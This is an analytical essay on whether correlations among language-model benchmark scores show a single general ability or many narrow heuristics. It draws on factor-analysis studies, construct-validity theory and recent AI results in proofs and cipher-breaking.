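Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, with some models included at several reasoning settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted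 for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the figure for people is typically 40% to 60%.

These percentages add little to the correlations themselves. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

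With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found.

High correlations don't require the benchmarks to have anything in common. Suppose ten benchmarks each need 100 rules, and no rule is useful on more than one benchmark. Models differ only in how much they have learned: the weakest has a 30% chance of knowing any given rule, the strongest has a 90% chance, and the rest are spread evenly between them. If a model's score is the share of a benchmark's rules that it knows, then

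- the variance due to differences between models is 0.6² / 12 = 0.03
- the average variance due to luck in which rules a model learned is 0.0021
- the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.03 / 0.0321 = 0.93

The first component would then account for 94% of the variance, even though the models have only separate, narrow rules. Krakauer mentions a related objection to *g* in people. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests that draw on overlapping sets of small processes will correlate even if the correlations have no single common cause.

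The common factor describes how models differ, not how any one of them works. It also can't reveal a shortcut that helps every model equally.

### Size, date and preparation

Scores may also rise together because newer and larger models are better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may be no real drop. After a similar adjustment, the variance explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%, in a sample of only 19 models and five benchmarks.

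Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the common factor is largely a proxy for model size. Among 4,395 models tested on 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. When Kearns rescaled the scores and added model size to the analysis, it produced three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling alone gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so adjusting for size contributed little to the change.

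Even a factor that tracked model size perfectly would fit both explanations, because a larger model may have more general ability or room for more heuristics.

Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left of the scores. Most of the correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is almost no evidence about the models, because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights. The remainders of each model's scores must therefore add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1 / (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition maths and graduate-level science (0.59), are more informative.

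Shared preparation is hard to separate from general ability, because developers train on similar web text and aim for the same well-known benchmarks, which could raise many scores together. But uneven preparation, where some models have trained more on a benchmark's task than others, should weaken the correlations between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even out preparation by fine-tuning 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks' training sets before testing them. The average agreement between two benchmarks' model rankings (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and the share of score variance explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%.

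This makes it unlikely that the common factor only reflects which developers had prepared for all the tests, but it doesn't show that the factor is a general ability to do the tasks. Tuning on a benchmark's training set also teaches that benchmark's shortcuts, and a stronger model may learn both the task and the shortcuts faster. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also brought rankings closer together, but adapted the models without training sets, which makes shortcuts learned from training sets a somewhat less likely explanation. However, a model can adapt to a question format without a training set.

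Tests that developers have had less reason to practise for might help show why scores rise together. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks like those psychologists use with people, and the first component accounted for only 39% of the variance. Less shared preparation would explain the lower figure, but so would noisier scores or a wider range of skills. Models' scores on this component still rose strongly with size, so shared practice for the usual benchmarks is probably not the only reason that scores rise together.

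### What a score can support

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Part of the evidence is convergent, meaning that different tests of the same ability agree. Researchers also look for discriminant evidence, meaning that tests of different abilities agree less. Without discriminant evidence, they can't rule out that two maths tests agree only because both reflect a model's general level or its skill at taking tests.

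Zhang and colleagues' results provide a check on both. Before the extra tuning, the collection's two maths benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly (0.55) as the average pair of benchmarks did (0.52), so their rankings reflected little that was specific to maths. After tuning, agreement between the maths benchmarks was 0.84, above the average of 0.76. Agreement among the nine language-understanding benchmarks was only 0.75, so as a group they still showed no sign of measuring something separate.

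Evidence that benchmarks measure distinct abilities can also depend on the method. Zhu found that four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work did not form a factor of their own. When he predicted each one's scores from the other 11 benchmarks, the average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The small gain suggests that one general score misses something, but when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the gain was not specific to professional or agentic work.

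In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They say researchers can conclude that a model will do about as well on new items from the same source if the test data are independent of the model and contain enough items randomly sampled from that source. Broader conclusions need further assumptions, which researchers should state and test. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, they should narrow the conclusion. For Llama 3, that would mean claiming that it can usually add numbers below 1,000, not that it can add in general.

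Whether a bag of heuristics counts as an ability depends partly on how we define an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three philosophical accounts of validity. One, the causal account, holds that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists inside the model and causes its scores. If thousands of unrelated rules produced the scores instead, a "reasoning test" would not measure reasoning. Another, the inferential account, requires only that the evidence support a particular use of the scores.

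Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other abilities and to observable results. For reasoning, he suggests starting with a theory of human abilities in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logic problems, and is related to working memory and other abilities. On this account, a large set of rules could count as reasoning if the model's results fitted the whole network.

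The main difficulty is choosing the network. Freiesleben accepts that abilities may be related differently in language models than in people, but starts from the human theory because readers will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense. A network also needs predictions that could fail. The invented models with separate rules would satisfy any network that predicted only positive correlations. A stronger prediction would be that extra training on logic problems improves planning but not spelling.

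### Why good results do not simply add up

Every test that Llama 3 passed in the arithmetic studies is consistent with both "it can add" and "it can add numbers below 1,000". Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects such cases to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. All emeralds examined so far are green, but they are also "grue", a word that applies to things first examined before a certain future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. The observations alone don't show which description will hold for emeralds first examined from that date on. Reynolds uses the term projectibility for the question of whether we are justified in extending a particular description from observed to unobserved cases.

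A chain of such extensions can fail even if each one has good evidence:

evidence for C₁ and evidence for C₂ do not together establish C₁ followed by C₂

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of the legal questions in a benchmark, and another study finds that lawyers catch 90% of the mistakes in drafts. Combining the figures suggests that only 0.5% of answers will still be wrong after review. But if the second study used drafts by junior lawyers, and reviewers catch only 40% of the model's mistakes because they are more plausible, the true figure is 3%, even if both studies are sound.

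Reynolds proposes checking whether each step ends with the same tested system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period that the next step starts with. This matters for any collection of benchmarks, because phrases such as "legal reasoning" can make very different tests look like evidence for a single claim. Reynolds allows that separate results can independently support the same narrow claim, and that a direct study of the intended use can make the benchmark unnecessary.

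### Success without an answer key

AI systems now solve problems that no benchmark contains, including open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which an AI proved in November 2026. The same month, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, with proofs that a computer had checked in the formal language Lean, as The Record reported. These problems had no answer key for the models to memorise, and cues such as answer length don't help a wrong proof pass a computer check.

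AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. A solution is usually easy to check if the text is long enough, because a wrong key is very unlikely to produce pages of sensible French. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI users had cracked most of it since mid-September. This is better evidence than a few isolated solutions, because the list was not selected from the models' successes.

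These results are strong evidence that the systems can find new solutions in mathematics and codebreaking, and the ciphers also required some knowledge of languages and history. They are weaker evidence of reliability. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99.3%, and a proof checker can identify it. A lawyer who asks one question and can't easily check the answer needs a much higher success rate per attempt.

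The successes also do not settle whether the models have one general ability or many narrower ones. A proof can combine known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians' proofs often do, and a large enough set of techniques might be all it requires. Rules that work only on a single benchmark cannot explain how the models solved problems that nobody had solved before. But these successes are not evidence that the models can give good medical advice or understand Swahili.
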